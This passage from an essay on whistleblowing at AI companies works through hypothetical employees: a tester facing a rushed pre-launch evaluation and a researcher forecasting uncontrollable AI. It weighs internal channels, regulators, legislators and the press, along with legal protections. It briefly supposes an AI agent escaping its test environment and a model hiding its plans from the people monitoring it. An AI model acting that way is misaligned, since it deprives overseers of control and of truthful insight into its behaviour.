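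A good explanation from the manager would change Victor's answer. For example, if the test computers have no internet connection, one run in ten may be plenty. If an agent has already escaped, Victor should skip the two days and tell the board and the authorities immediately.

Victor may also find that a rule does apply. Kodama and Chen note that the EU's code of practice recommends giving evaluators at least 20 working days with a model before release. Only 15 working days remain between 1 March and the launch. If his company has signed the code and its evaluators haven't started, he can show an official a written standard that the schedule doesn't meet.

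### Ruth: a forecast of catastrophe

Ruth works on training methods. She thinks it more likely than not that within ten years some company will build AI that nobody can control, and that most people will die as a result.

No harm could be more serious than the one she predicts, but nobody can verify her forecast in advance. Other experts can only check her reasoning. No single company can stop the race, but governments might be able to through laws and agreements with one another. She should therefore warn legislators first. She has no secrets to disclose, so she can publish her forecast at the same time without first going through internal channels.

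She doesn't have to resign to do this. When Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar presented their bill to ban superintelligence in September 2026, several current employees of AI companies endorsed it. Boston 25 News' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* names Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, and Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind. Scholz said he wasn't speaking for his employer and called an existential catastrophe the "most likely outcome" of the current path. Their endorsements gave worried readers a specific bill to ask their representatives to support.

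Ruth estimates that she has years, so she can choose when to speak. *AISN #81* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes a surge of public attention to AI risk in the days after Jacob Coxon's September 2026 resignation post. But the House then had only one working week left before a break that lasted until after the midterm elections (WLRN, *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?*, 2026). A forecaster with no deadline would do better to speak when committees are choosing witnesses and drafting bills, such as in the first months of a new Congress.

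She could also help legislators with details that a general warning leaves out. In *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, Wiblin criticises a draft federal bill that he says Anthropic had circulated privately. It would let the government halt the training of a model only if it proved to a federal court that the risk was imminent, and each order would expire after 45 days. Wiblin thinks it unclear whether a credible 10% chance of human extinction within a year would count as "present or impending", the draft's wording. Ruth's forecast is about this kind of risk, so she could ask a committee to change the definition.

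If she doesn't want to speak under her own name, she could ask for a private briefing. Casar's office would probably take her call. After Axios reported in November 2026 on anonymous staff who feared their companies' unreleased models, he wrote that Americans "deserve to hear directly from these employees", according to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models Are Too*.

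The law gives Ruth almost no protection. California's definition of catastrophic risk, as reproduced in Counsel Stack's *California § 1107*, requires a "foreseeable and material risk" from a particular developer's model, but her forecast is about the whole industry. She would be relying on her employer's tolerance, which is hard to predict. Mowshowitz quotes Mikita Balesni, who wrote publicly while working at OpenAI that AI was more than 10% likely to kill all humans. Korbak wrote that he was "very happy" to be allowed to say he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did. OpenAI later dismissed both men. It denies that it did so because of their statements, but a colleague who wants to post something similar can't be sure.

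If Ruth sees an internal test in which a model hid its plans from the people monitoring it, she should take that result through the same steps as Victor.

### Objections to these answers

A defender of strict internal escalation would want Hannah to go to the board before the Attorney General. That is reasonable if she can reach a director within her two weeks, but it doesn't justify waiting for a quarterly report, especially since California law lets her choose between internal and external channels.

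The same person would object much more strongly to Victor's report to a regulator on 3 March. A tester sees only some of his company's safeguards. If testers went to a regulator whenever a manager shortened a schedule, managers might stop showing them the schedules, and officials would have hundreds of reports to read. These are good reasons to ask the manager first and find out what other safeguards exist. But a rule that made Victor wait for the monthly update would in practice prevent him from warning anyone outside the company before the launch. Ruth's employer could fairly ask her to make clear that she speaks only for herself, as Scholz did.

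Wiblin argues that there often won't be time to wait for governments, and that companies respond to public criticism partly because they fear their staff will conclude they are "the bad guys". A defender of early publicity could therefore say that Hannah should publish at once, since her evidence contains nothing dangerous. That would save about two weeks, but she would give up her legal protection and might embarrass colleagues who had run the test somewhere else. There is less to dispute in Ruth's case, because she can already go public on the first day.

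The argument for publicity is strongest in Victor's case. If neither the board nor the regulator has acted by 15 March, a journalist may be the only person outside the company who can still affect the launch. By then Victor would have tried the internal channels as far as time allowed, and he has documents. De George's conditions would probably permit him to go public if the danger is serious enough, but they wouldn't oblige him to, because he can't be confident that a news story would delay the launch.

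He would also be taking a large personal risk. California wouldn't protect him for talking to the press, and the "Public disclosures" chapter of the EU's Whistleblower Directive would protect him only if he had a contract under EU law and evidence of a breach. Novakovic describes what happened after Jeff Morris took his complaint about the Commonwealth Bank of Australia to the media. The bank dismissed the planners responsible, and a national inquiry followed. But Morris lost his job, his family left him under the financial strain, and he developed post-traumatic stress disorder. Victor should talk to a lawyer in the first week of March, while he still has other options.
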